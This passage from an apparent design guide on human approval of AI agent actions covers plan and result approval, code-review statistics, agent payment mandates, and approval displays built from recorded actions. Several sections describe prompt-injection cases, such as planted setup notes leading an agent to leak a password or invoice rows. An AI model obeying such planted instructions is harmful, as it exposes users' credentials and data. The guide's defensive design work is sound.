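Each step with an outside effect should therefore name the operation, its target and any limit, and mention whether someone can undo it. Lookups and preparation can share a single line or stay out of the plan altogether. Larkfield's 12 calls would then need only four steps:

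1. Pay up to $30 to renew larkfield.example for one year. A refund depends on the registrar's terms.
2. Change the record for larkfield.example to the new server's address. Larkfield can change it back.
3. Change the record for www.larkfield.example to the same address. Larkfield can change it back.
4. Email the staff mailing list about the move. Nobody can unsend the email.

The plan should end with a line stating that the agent will make no other payments, send no other messages and change no other records. Without it, an approver can't tell whether an action is missing from the plan because the agent won't take it or because the agent left it out as too minor to mention.

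An omission is easier to notice when each step in a plan has only one effect, as the currency task showed. More text doesn't necessarily help. One participant in the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju called the plans "far, far too detailed", and others asked for simpler ways to rearrange them.

When a detail doesn't exist yet as the agent writes the plan, the agent should mark the gap and stop there, for example by promising to ask about any other record that points to the old server. He, Demartini and Gadiraju also suggest showing beside each step the operation that the agent expects to perform, so users can see the effect of their edits before execution. For servers and networks, tools such as Terraform can compute the list of changes from the system's current state instead of relying on a model's prediction.

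## Asking for approval of a result: code changes, drafts and purchases

When someone approves a result, the agent finishes the work first, and the approver judges the edited files, the written email or the filled shopping cart. The approver doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, as they would when approving a plan. The steps along the way need no separate approval, so the agent can work for an hour without interrupting anyone.

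### Holding the work back until the "yes"

Approving a result protects people only if the result has no outside effect until they agree. An agent can meet this condition by working as programmers already do. It saves its changes on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and opens a pull request, which proposes adding them to the main version. The main version stays the same until somebody merges the request. Similarly, an email can wait in a draft folder and a purchase can wait in an unpaid cart. At a checkpoint, by contrast, the work has already taken effect, so rejecting it can lead to repairs but can't prevent the effects.

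The agent must also be unable to release the work itself. If Larkfield's agent has a password that lets it send mail, only the model's good behaviour stops it from sending a draft before anyone approves it. The designer should let the agent create drafts but not send them, open pull requests but not merge them, and fill a cart but not pay with the company card. After a person approves the result, the harness carries out the last step with access the agent never has.

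Putting a result in a staging area can have effects before anyone approves it. Opening a pull request often starts automated tests, which run the agent's new code and may have access to company passwords. Colleagues can read a draft in a shared folder, and some shopping carts reserve items, such as the last ticket to a concert.

Michael and Roesner observed the Claude chatbot drafting an email without approval. This would be acceptable under this approach, provided that a person must always approve sending. The product should then label the setting so that users know whether it covers drafting or only sending.

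Some systems have no staging area. A DNS provider, for example, usually applies a change as soon as it receives one. If Larkfield's harness can't preview the new records the way infrastructure tools preview changes to servers, the designer has to ask for approval of the call instead of the result.

### What a diff leaves out

For code, the approver normally sees a diff. Software computes the diff from the files, so it doesn't depend on the agent's description of its changes. It shows unrequested edits as plainly as requested ones.

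Suppose Larkfield asks the agent to repair the contact form on its website. The agent opens a settings file that contains the mail server's password, uses the password to send a test message, downloads a package from the internet and changes one line of code. The diff contains that one line. It leaves out:

- the data the agent read, because opening a file changes nothing in it;
- the network requests it made, including any that sent the password to somebody else;
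- the credentials it used, and what it did with them in other systems;
- changes to files outside the project, such as the shell's settings.

A harness can attach to the diff a short list of the outside files the agent read, the sites it contacted and the credentials it used. An approver who sees an unfamiliar site on the list can immediately change any password that may have leaked. But the approver sees the list only after a leak has happened, so only a sandbox or a rule on the call itself can prevent one.

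Even for the code, a diff can be hard to judge, because the effect of a changed line depends on lines that didn't change. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that reading a diff is a poor way for people to catch errors in AI-written code. It claims that coding agents now do every part of a reviewer's job at least as well as people, and that companies that insist on human review will create a review backlog without preserving quality.

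The next study gives good support for the prediction about queues. The claim about replacing reviewers is weaker when a review depends on what the company wanted, because a second agent can't tell that from the code.

### How much review agent-written code gets

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

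The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed at about 50%. Automated review rose from roughly 19% to 84%.

These shares don't show how the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests before the growth, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were writing more in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

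The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. He and colleagues cite a 2018 study of code review at Google which observed that larger changes attract more attention from reviewers. At this company, however, a smaller share of the work got a comment as the size and volume of pull requests grew.

The decline in review had no visible effect on the simplest measures of quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline, because they would miss code that is getting harder to maintain or a security hole that nobody has found yet.

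Reviewers did scrutinize AI-authored code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The thinner review therefore affected all code, and the most likely cause is that people ran out of time. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and, late in the study, began approving some changes automatically, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

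Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, studied open-source projects, where strangers can propose changes. They compared pull requests from the same projects and period. The table combines their figures for contributors with different amounts of earlier work in a project. "No feedback" means nobody commented on or reviewed the request except the person who opened it or an AI bot.

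| Who opened the pull request | Share merged | Merged with no feedback | Comments per merged request | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent, from its own account | 55% | 2% | 3.3 | 2.4 days |
| A person working with an agent | 81% | 79% | 0.3 | 0.4 days |
| A person alone | 83% | 20% | 2.8 | 3.1 days |

People comment on almost all code changes that list the agent as the author, and they reject nearly half of them. When a person submits work written with an agent, four out of five merged requests receive no comments from anyone else. The effect was strongest for people who had written none of the project's existing code. Their merged requests took about four hours on average, whereas newcomers working without AI waited longest.

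Even when a request has no comments, the person who submitted it may have read the agent's work closely beforehand, and in a small project may also have merged it. Gao and colleagues suggest that many of these changes were easy, but they didn't examine the reasons. Usually there is no second reviewer, so the designer of an approval step shouldn't assume that someone will later catch what the first approver let through.

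Other studies of pull requests have conflicting results on comments. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), requests from all five agents merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites two further studies. Zhong, Noei and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated requests get no review, and that people who do take part are often steering the agent rather than checking its code independently. Part of the conflict probably comes from mixing agents' own requests with those of people who use agents, since Gao and colleagues found opposite patterns for the two.

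In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of reviewers' comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, compared with 17% for agent-written code. A reviewer can ask the colleague who wrote a line why it is there. An agent can also generate an explanation on request, but this may not be the reason the line exists.

Approval can also depend on things other than the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of a merge, for both human and agent work. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions were more structured, though this doesn't show whether they reviewed those requests as carefully.

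All of these studies count reviews, comments and merges, so none of them gives an unsafe approval rate.

### Accepting code without understanding it

An approver who doesn't understand a result can't judge it well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own program, such as what a piece of it did. They didn't know in advance that they would be asked.

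Students who used the agent completed the game more accurately but scored much lower on the questions. Their scores also varied with how they accepted the agent's edits. The six who sometimes typed their next instruction, which accepted the pending edits automatically, averaged 61.5%. The 20 who used an "Accept All" button averaged 66.4%, and the seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 77.7%. Many students used more than one method, so the groups overlap.

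The 16-percentage-point difference in understanding can't be attributed to the file-by-file button alone, because the students who used it had also done better on a skills quiz before the task (71%, compared with 60% for those who accepted changes automatically), and skill predicted understanding in both halves of the study. Balepur and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. The file-by-file group still scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code, so closer reviewing may not fully replace writing code.

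Some students said they felt no need to review the edits because they could see the game working in a preview. A preview is a good way to check that the requested feature works, but it doesn't reveal problems in features the approver doesn't think to try. One student complained that the agent changed unexpected places and sometimes broke working functions. A result screen for code should therefore show the preview beside a list of changed files, with any files outside the request listed first.

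### Approving a cart or approving limits

Payment companies have gone furthest in defining what a person approves when an agent finishes a task. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by agents, in September 2025. In April 2026, it released the current version, 0.2, and donated the protocol to an industry standards body, the FIDO Alliance (2026). The main addition in version 0.2 was a way for agents to pay while the user is away, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

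AP2 records each authorisation in a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay. Descriptions of version 0.1, such as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), speak of an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money, and each can be closed (for one exact purchase) or open (for any purchase within certain limits). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes:

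| | Exact cart ("Human Present") | Limits ("Human Not Present") |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final cart and its payment | Conditions, such as the item and a maximum price |
| When | After the agent has filled the cart | Before there is a cart |
| Who authorises the final purchase | The user | The agent, using its own digital key |
| What the merchant checks | That this is the cart it offered and the user approved | That the agent's cart also meets the user's conditions |

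In both modes, the user approves on a screen that no language model may operate. When the user approves an exact cart, the merchant has already signed its contents, committing to fulfill that order. Cryptographic links tie the payment to the same cart.

When a user approves an exact cart, they are approving a result. Approving limits is closer to a narrow session grant, because the user agrees before there is a specific purchase to review. This suits goods that sell out in minutes, but the user can't catch a wrong choice before the agent buys it.

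AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Any merchant's software can check the price, but "near the main stage" has to become something equally definite, such as a list of seating blocks, because AP2 requires every type of limit to come with a procedure for checking it. If the agent lists the wrong blocks, the software will enforce the wrong limit.

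AP2 has two safeguards against this. The agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user must confirm it. A merchant that is unsure what the user needs can require the user to return and confirm. The text the agent repeats back is in effect a short plan, and people often trust flawed plans.

American Express plans to protect cardholders from some agent errors but warns that claims may fail when the instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The article also reports that on 13 October the company released its own framework for recording a customer's instructions, which is not yet in live use. In a survey the article mentions, 58% of respondents worried that an agent could buy the wrong item and 60% worried about overspending. Showing users the exact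 cart gives them a chance to catch both problems, while a budget limit addresses only overspending.

Neither mode protects the shopping that comes before the approval. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats in version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of system. An attacker can use false product data or a planted instruction to lead the agent to fill the wrong cart, without forging a signature. The user then signs a valid cart that isn't what they would have chosen. A careful person can spot a strange item or price on the approval screen, but not a cheaper offer that the agent left out. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats on a system they built themselves, since no complete public one existed. Their results don't show how often such attacks happen.

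Limits that last for months create another difficulty. If Larkfield allows its agent $200 a year for domains, each registrar can see its own sale but not what the agent has spent elsewhere. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework in which merchants and banks could consult a shared record of what the customer authorised, including cumulative budgets. Until that record exists, Larkfield's own harness or card issuer has to keep the running total.

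### Browser agents and the last click

A browser agent shops by clicking on ordinary websites, which makes it harder to stop before it buys something. The harness receives a click on "Place order" as the same type of call as a click on "Next". To ask for approval at the right moment, it has to recognise the page or the button, and some shops charge a saved card after a single click without showing a cart.

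Companies' products offer uneven protection here. In Michael and Roesner's trials, ChatGPT's agent mode had no run-time approval, so users had no guaranteed pause before a payment or a message. Google's AP2 avoids the problem of recognising buttons by moving the confirmation to a separate screen, but it works only where the merchant and the payment companies support it. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that Anthropic has published sample code for shopping agents that can help a customer build a cart before payment. A developer who uses it would have a natural point to ask for the customer's approval, after the cart is built and before payment.

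The safest arrangement is to leave a browser agent unable to complete a purchase or send a message, so that safety doesn't depend on recognising the last click. If the browser has no saved card and is not logged in to an account that can pay, the agent can fill a cart but cannot buy anything. The user then opens the cart, reads it on the merchant's own page and pays. Similarly, the agent can draft messages in an account that lacks permission to send them.

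### Which of Larkfield's errors a result review catches

Suppose Larkfield's harness holds back all three results: the filled cart, the new set of DNS records and the email. The table lists some errors the agent could make and what the approver would see before agreeing.

| Error | What the approver sees | Can the approver stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The cart contains a three-year renewal and an extra service | Both items with their prices | Yes |
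| The new records leave out the mail record | A `mail` row with nothing opposite it | Yes, if they ask what the record does |
| Both changed records have the wrong server address | An address that looks plausible | Only by comparing it with the hosting account |
| The email tells staff the wrong date for the move | The full text | Yes, if they know the date |
| The agent sent the registrar password to a site named in planted setup notes | Nothing unusual | No, the password has already left |
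| The agent uploaded the staff mailing list to an outside website to tidy its format | A normal draft | No, the addresses have already left |
| A colleague added a record while the request was waiting | An outdated "before" list | Only if the harness compares the records again |

The approver is most likely to catch errors that are visible in the finished work and contradict something they know. The wrong address is visible too, but they are unlikely to remember the right one. The harness could automatically compare the address with the one in the hosting account and warn the approver if they differ.

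The deletion was caught in time only because the harness held back the record changes. If it had made them first and then shown the before-and-after list, incoming mail would already have been failing while the approver read the list. Even if the approver accepts all three results together, an email announcing that the website has moved should stay in the draft folder until the record changes have worked.

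Preventing the two leaks requires controls during the work. Larkfield could keep the registrar password in the harness, which would log in on the agent's behalf, and allow network access only to the registrar, the DNS provider and the hosting company. The agent could still prepare all three results without interruption, but it couldn't send the password or the mailing list to an unapproved site.

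## Showing an action so that the approver can judge it

When a system has no staging area, as with Larkfield's DNS provider, the approver has to judge the request itself, using whatever the screen provides. A designer can choose among four displays:

- The raw call is the exact command or request that the harness will run.
- An explained call adds a sentence or two in plain language about what the command does.
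- A full log adds the user's original instruction and everything the agent has done so far, in order of time.
- A consequence statement tells the approver what the action, together with earlier steps, will bring about. Each claim links to the recorded steps that support it.

### One command and one request in four forms

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex asked to run a dense shell script, although the user only wanted to replace one word in a file. Slightly shortened, the script was:

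```
set -e; [ -f ../foo ] || exit 1; sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo; rg -n "replaced|hello" ../foo || true
```

Larkfield's deletion is short by comparison. If the agent contacts the DNS provider directly, the raw request might be `DELETE /zones/larkfield.example/records/8841`. The table shows both actions in each form.

| Display | The script | The deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw call | The line of code above | `DELETE /zones/larkfield.example/records/8841` |
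| Explained call | "Checks that the file `foo` exists, replaces 'hello' with 'replaced' and prints the matching lines." | "Deletes the DNS record `mail`, which points to the old server." |
| Full log | The user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the script | The user's instruction, the eight earlier calls with their results, and the deletion |
| Consequence statement | "One line of `/home/user/foo` will change from 'hello' to 'replaced'. No other file will change." A link opens the line before and after. | "Incoming mail will stop, because other mail servers deliver to this name." A link opens the DNS entry that sends mail there. The user's instruction appears above. |

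Only someone fluent in shell commands could tell from the raw script that it is harmless. With the explanation, anyone who knows what the file is for could judge the script. From the consequence statement, the approver also learns that nothing else will change, which they would otherwise have to take on trust.

Even an expert couldn't judge the raw deletion without first looking up record 8841. The explanation is accurate but makes the deletion look sensible, since a record that points to the old server sounds like a leftover. The missing fact is in the full log, where the list of records from call 4 includes an entry that directs incoming mail to mail.larkfield.example. A network engineer who had a minute to read the log might spot it. Only the consequence statement would let Larkfield's office manager decide without knowing what a DNS record is.

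Software can produce this statement with a fixed rule that searches the other records for the name before deleting it. But someone has to write a rule for each kind of action, so consequence statements take much more work to build than the other displays.

### What the text of a command leaves out

A short command can be as uninformative as a long one. Besides `cargo build`, Zhong and colleagues cite `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports they studied.

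*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists other shell constructs that run more than they show, such as a command whose name is stored in a variable, or a wrapper that executes its own argument. One tool for managing groups of servers can start a program named in its settings file even when the command only reads something. The paper proposes that a harness run a command without asking only if it can read every character exactly as the shell will, although the paper's own harness doesn't yet meet this standard. The same test would be useful for the display. If a command fails it, the prompt should warn the approver that the command may do more than its text shows.

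Another approach is to run the command and show what it did. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed a list of modified, deleted and renamed files and accepted the changes. In one example, the command is only the name of a script, but the list shows that the script added an attacker's key to the user's login settings and deleted a security log. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, and names the file.

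In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage in YoloFS's report and reversed it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, so they stayed in the list for the user to judge. YoloFS works only for files on the user's machine, so it would not help with Larkfield's deletion.

### Explanations on demand

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), pressing Ctrl+E at a supported shell prompt explains the command and its risk without running it. Because the explanation appears only on request, the prompt stays short for people who already understand the command.

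If an explanation appears only when the approver presses a key, the approver has to suspect a problem before seeing it. About a fifth of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* approve by default, and they are unlikely to ask for an explanation. One interviewee had no reason to ask because he thought he understood the request, but after he approved it, the agent did something he didn't expect. A designer could show the explanation automatically for deletions, payments and other risky calls, and require a keypress for the rest.

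An explanation based only on the command's text has the same gaps as the text. The approver can learn from it that `python3 setup.py` runs a script, but not what the script does.

Soldani suggests five questions to ask before approving a command:

- Which files, account or machine does it affect?
- Does it name its target exactly or use a broad wildcard?
- Is it reversible?
- Could it expose a password or key in its output?
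- Could the agent get the same information by only reading something first?

Software can often answer the first three, so a good prompt would include those answers instead of relying on the approver to ask.

### What Android users understood in 2012

Plain words don't guarantee understanding either. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested the screen that Android phones showed before installing an app. It listed the permissions the app wanted, each with a small label under a large category heading. Among 308 users surveyed online and 25 observed in a laboratory, 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group had never noticed that the screen contained them.

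In a multiple-choice quiz, 302 people from the online group each answered three questions about what a permission allowed. Only 21% of the answers included every correct option and no wrong one, and eight people (3%) got all three questions right. Overall, 53% of the answers included something correct. Many people knew roughly what a permission was about but misjudged how much it allowed.

The large headings caused some of these mistakes. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Of the 83 people asked about it, 30 correctly chose placing calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. In the laboratory, one person took "Personal information" to include his passwords, although the small label described the permission as reading contact data. Another participant explained, "I know what they mean in terms of the face value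 of the words".

People who had owned an Android phone for longer did no better on the quiz, so designers can't rely on users to learn the vocabulary through practice. The figures don't apply to agents, because Android listed everything an app might ever do, whereas an approval request can name one exact action. But an agent's prompt would repeat Android's mistake if it showed "DNS change" in large type and the record's name in small type. The heading should describe the effect, such as "Incoming mail will stop".

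*Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) applies the Android findings to the files that describe an agent's add-on skills. Users also have to understand these files before deciding what to allow.

### When every step looks harmless

While a single call causes all the harm at Larkfield, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the harm comes from how the steps combine. An agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices. The user allows it to send the outside auditor the totals, but not the rows behind them. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

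The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. An approver could check every part of this request and find nothing wrong, but approving it would send the auditor what the user wanted to withhold. Asking for approval of each earlier call wouldn't solve the problem, because copying rows into a local file is a normal part of reconciling invoices.

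Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative if an approver can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. An approver can recognise a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, from the tool call and its arguments alone.

Their display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, has four parts. It quotes the user's instruction word for word, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and states the combined effect just above the buttons. It also highlights the recorded steps behind that statement, and the approver can open them. In the invoice case, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send this file to the auditor. The statement doesn't label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare the action with the instruction.

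### An experiment with four displays

Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 people per display. Each person judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

| Display | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
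|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the drop in harmful approvals came from giving people more information. Participants approved 66 of 120 harmful requests with the short description, 39 with the full log, which added information, and 29 with the consequence display, which reorganised it.

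It remained uncertain whether reorganising the same facts helps. After adjusting for task type, task length and trial order, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence display lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that reorganising lowers the rate at all, but the reduction could be very small. The comprehension gain of about five points over the log was also uncertain. The evidence for saving time was slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

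A designer who lacks the resources to build consequence statements should therefore at least show the exact arguments, the user's instruction and the earlier steps. Reviewing these takes more effort than reading a short description. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, approvers' ratings averaged 44 for the full log, 43 for the consequence display and 27 for the short description.

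The consequence display did best in 12-step tasks, where a log takes the most work to read. People approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the display and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30. One sentence may be too short when, for example, the agent copies rows into a spreadsheet, merges it with another and compresses the result. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such chains, but haven't tested either.

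### When the fuller display is worth the time

The median times in this experiment, 16 and 33 seconds, are the ones used earlier for the attention budget of 200 calls. Whether the extra 17 seconds are worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. Compared with the short description, the consequence display prevented about 31 harmful approvals per 100 harmful requests. It also led people to refuse about 6 more of every 100 legitimate requests, although a difference that small could be chance. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful,

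extra time per harmful approval prevented = 16.9 seconds ÷ (0.308 × *h*).

If one request in five is harmful, the fuller display takes under five minutes of reading and leads to less than one additional refusal of a legitimate request. If one in a hundred is harmful, it takes about an hour and a half of reading and leads to 19 such refusals. That could still be worthwhile for a $50,000 payment, but not for a spelling correction. A designer should therefore save the fuller display for calls that a rule or an automated reviewer has already marked as risky.

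This calculation probably overstates how well every display would work in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were harmful and participants had nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among routine ones, approved it far more often than any group in this experiment approved harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare. They describe their analysis, which they didn't preregister, as exploratory.

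### Where consequence statements come from

The volunteers saw statements that the researchers knew to be correct. In real use, software has to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual calls and their effects and ignores the agent's own account. It also tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a file after reading several others, the new file inherits all their origins:

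origins(new file) ⊇ origins(file 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(file *k*),

where ⊇ means "includes at least". The rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it.

That caution makes the statement harder to word. "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" would also be true of the report the user asked for, because its summary totals come from raw invoice rows too. The statement should make clear whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

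In a test without human participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed 7 and reported too little evidence to judge the other 6. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. The figure for cumulative violations fell to 60% when the researchers turned off the tracking of origins, and to 64% when they removed part of the event record. A company whose tools don't report all their effects would have a similar gap.

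The monitor can also block actions by itself. When the harness stopped everything the monitor flagged or couldn't judge, one test agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and the other's fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. About a tenth of the harmful actions the agents proposed got through, whereas people shown the best display approved 24%. The two tests used different cases, but the result raises the question of why a person should decide at all.

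One reason is that the monitor needs a restriction to enforce. In the invoice case, the user had ruled out sending anything but totals. Larkfield's manager never mentioned mail, so a monitor would have no rule against deleting the record. Only a person would recognise that the company needs its mail. Hossain and colleagues propose that software block clear violations and send the cases it can't judge to a person, with the missing evidence named on screen.

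### Faster checking with false confidence

A clearer display can also make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants judged finished answers, so the results apply only indirectly to requests for approval.

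In the first study, people used the agent's normal log, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

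The second study compared three summaries of the log. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, which could explain part of the gap. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart's poor result is a reason to test diagrams before using them to show long chains of steps.

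In the third study, the researchers compared the full log alone with a design that combined it with the checklist. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the combined design and 271 with the log alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the combined design and 3.6 with the log alone. The study had 12 participants, so all these differences are imprecise. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes it.

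The checklist showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met. The researchers placed the ticks by hand from that record, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. A display that repeats the agent's account, like any summary the agent writes about itself, also repeats the agent's mistakes and makes them more convincing to the approver.

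Hossain and colleagues found the opposite effect on confidence. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log. The display's statements came from recorded events, were correct and gave no verdict, whereas the ticks were verdicts and were sometimes wrong. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and nobody has tested them separately.

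### Do summaries invite people to stop checking?

A consequence statement may make people feel free to skip the evidence. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants behaved this way. One expected to check only some of a long list of requirements but was still glad to have the list. Hossain and colleagues share the concern and call for an experiment in which researchers show people deliberately wrong summaries and count how many they catch.

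People don't check much without summaries either. When shown the short description, participants approved more than half the harmful requests. Full logs also get little attention in practice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who spot-checked their agents' work instead of reviewing all of it. Without a summary, most approvers would read a command or a title, so a correct summary would usually leave them better informed.

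That defence fails when the summary is wrong. An approver who sees only `report.csv` knows that they haven't looked inside the file, but a false statement that it contains totals would remove that doubt. Three precautions follow from the studies. The statement should describe the effect without judging it or recommending an answer, as the prompts in Yan's experiment did. The evidence one click away should be the record itself, not another summary. The screen should also list what the software couldn't establish. Participants in the trace studies valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. Larkfield's screen could add, "The harness could not check whether anyone still uses these mailboxes."

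### Choosing a display for the audience

Developers can read commands, so they should always see the exact text. Above it, the prompt should show the task and any effect outside the project folder, because developers most often step in to correct a mismatch with the task. For routine commands, an explanation can stay hidden until the developer presses a key. Developers also want evidence they can inspect. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67% of practitioners said they check the agent's logs or reasoning, and 63% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. But 73% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, so a designer shouldn't expect them to ask for help whenever they need it.

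Office workers usually know the business better than they know the software. Larkfield's manager can judge "Incoming mail will stop" but not `records/8841`. Approval requests for people like her should put the consequence statement first, show the original instruction beside it, and use names instead of numbers and codes. The raw call should remain available so that she can forward the request to a technical colleague. A forwarding button would be more useful than a longer explanation, because some requests should go to someone else for a decision.

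Consumers have the least time and nobody to forward a request to. A consumer's screen could follow the everyday categories in Yan's rules and state how much money will leave the account, who will receive what, and whether the user can undo the action. Makers of cryptocurrency wallets have tried to do this for payments that few users could otherwise understand. A full log wouldn't help a consumer, and neither would a line marked "unknown", which they have no practical way to investigate. If the harness can't fill in one of the facts on the screen, it should refuse the action until it can.

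## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

An approval screen protects people only if the harness runs the same action that the screen showed and the person approved. An agent that writes its own description of an action can describe it incorrectly, and a call can change after the person approves it but before it runs.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls this property consent integrity and sets four conditions for it:

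- Trusted software works out the description from the actual call, not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as data leaving the machine or a deletion that nobody can undo.
- The agent can neither alter the approval screen nor answer it.
- No other action can run under the approval.

Meeting these conditions requires both trusted rendering and binding. Trusted rendering means building the approval screen from the actual call, with code the agent cannot influence. Binding stops the harness from running anything other than the approved call. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent harnesses in *Approve What, Exactly?*. They could test binding in eight, and in four of those the action could still change after approval.

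### Where the requirement comes from

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in the 1990s for digital signatures. Signing software computes the signature from a file's bytes, but the signer reads what the screen displays. If the display doesn't match the bytes, the signature is still mathematically valid and commits the signer to something they never read. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh point out that a faulty or compromised computer can wrongly impose liability on signers or relieve them of it, and that people may sign on computers they don't control.

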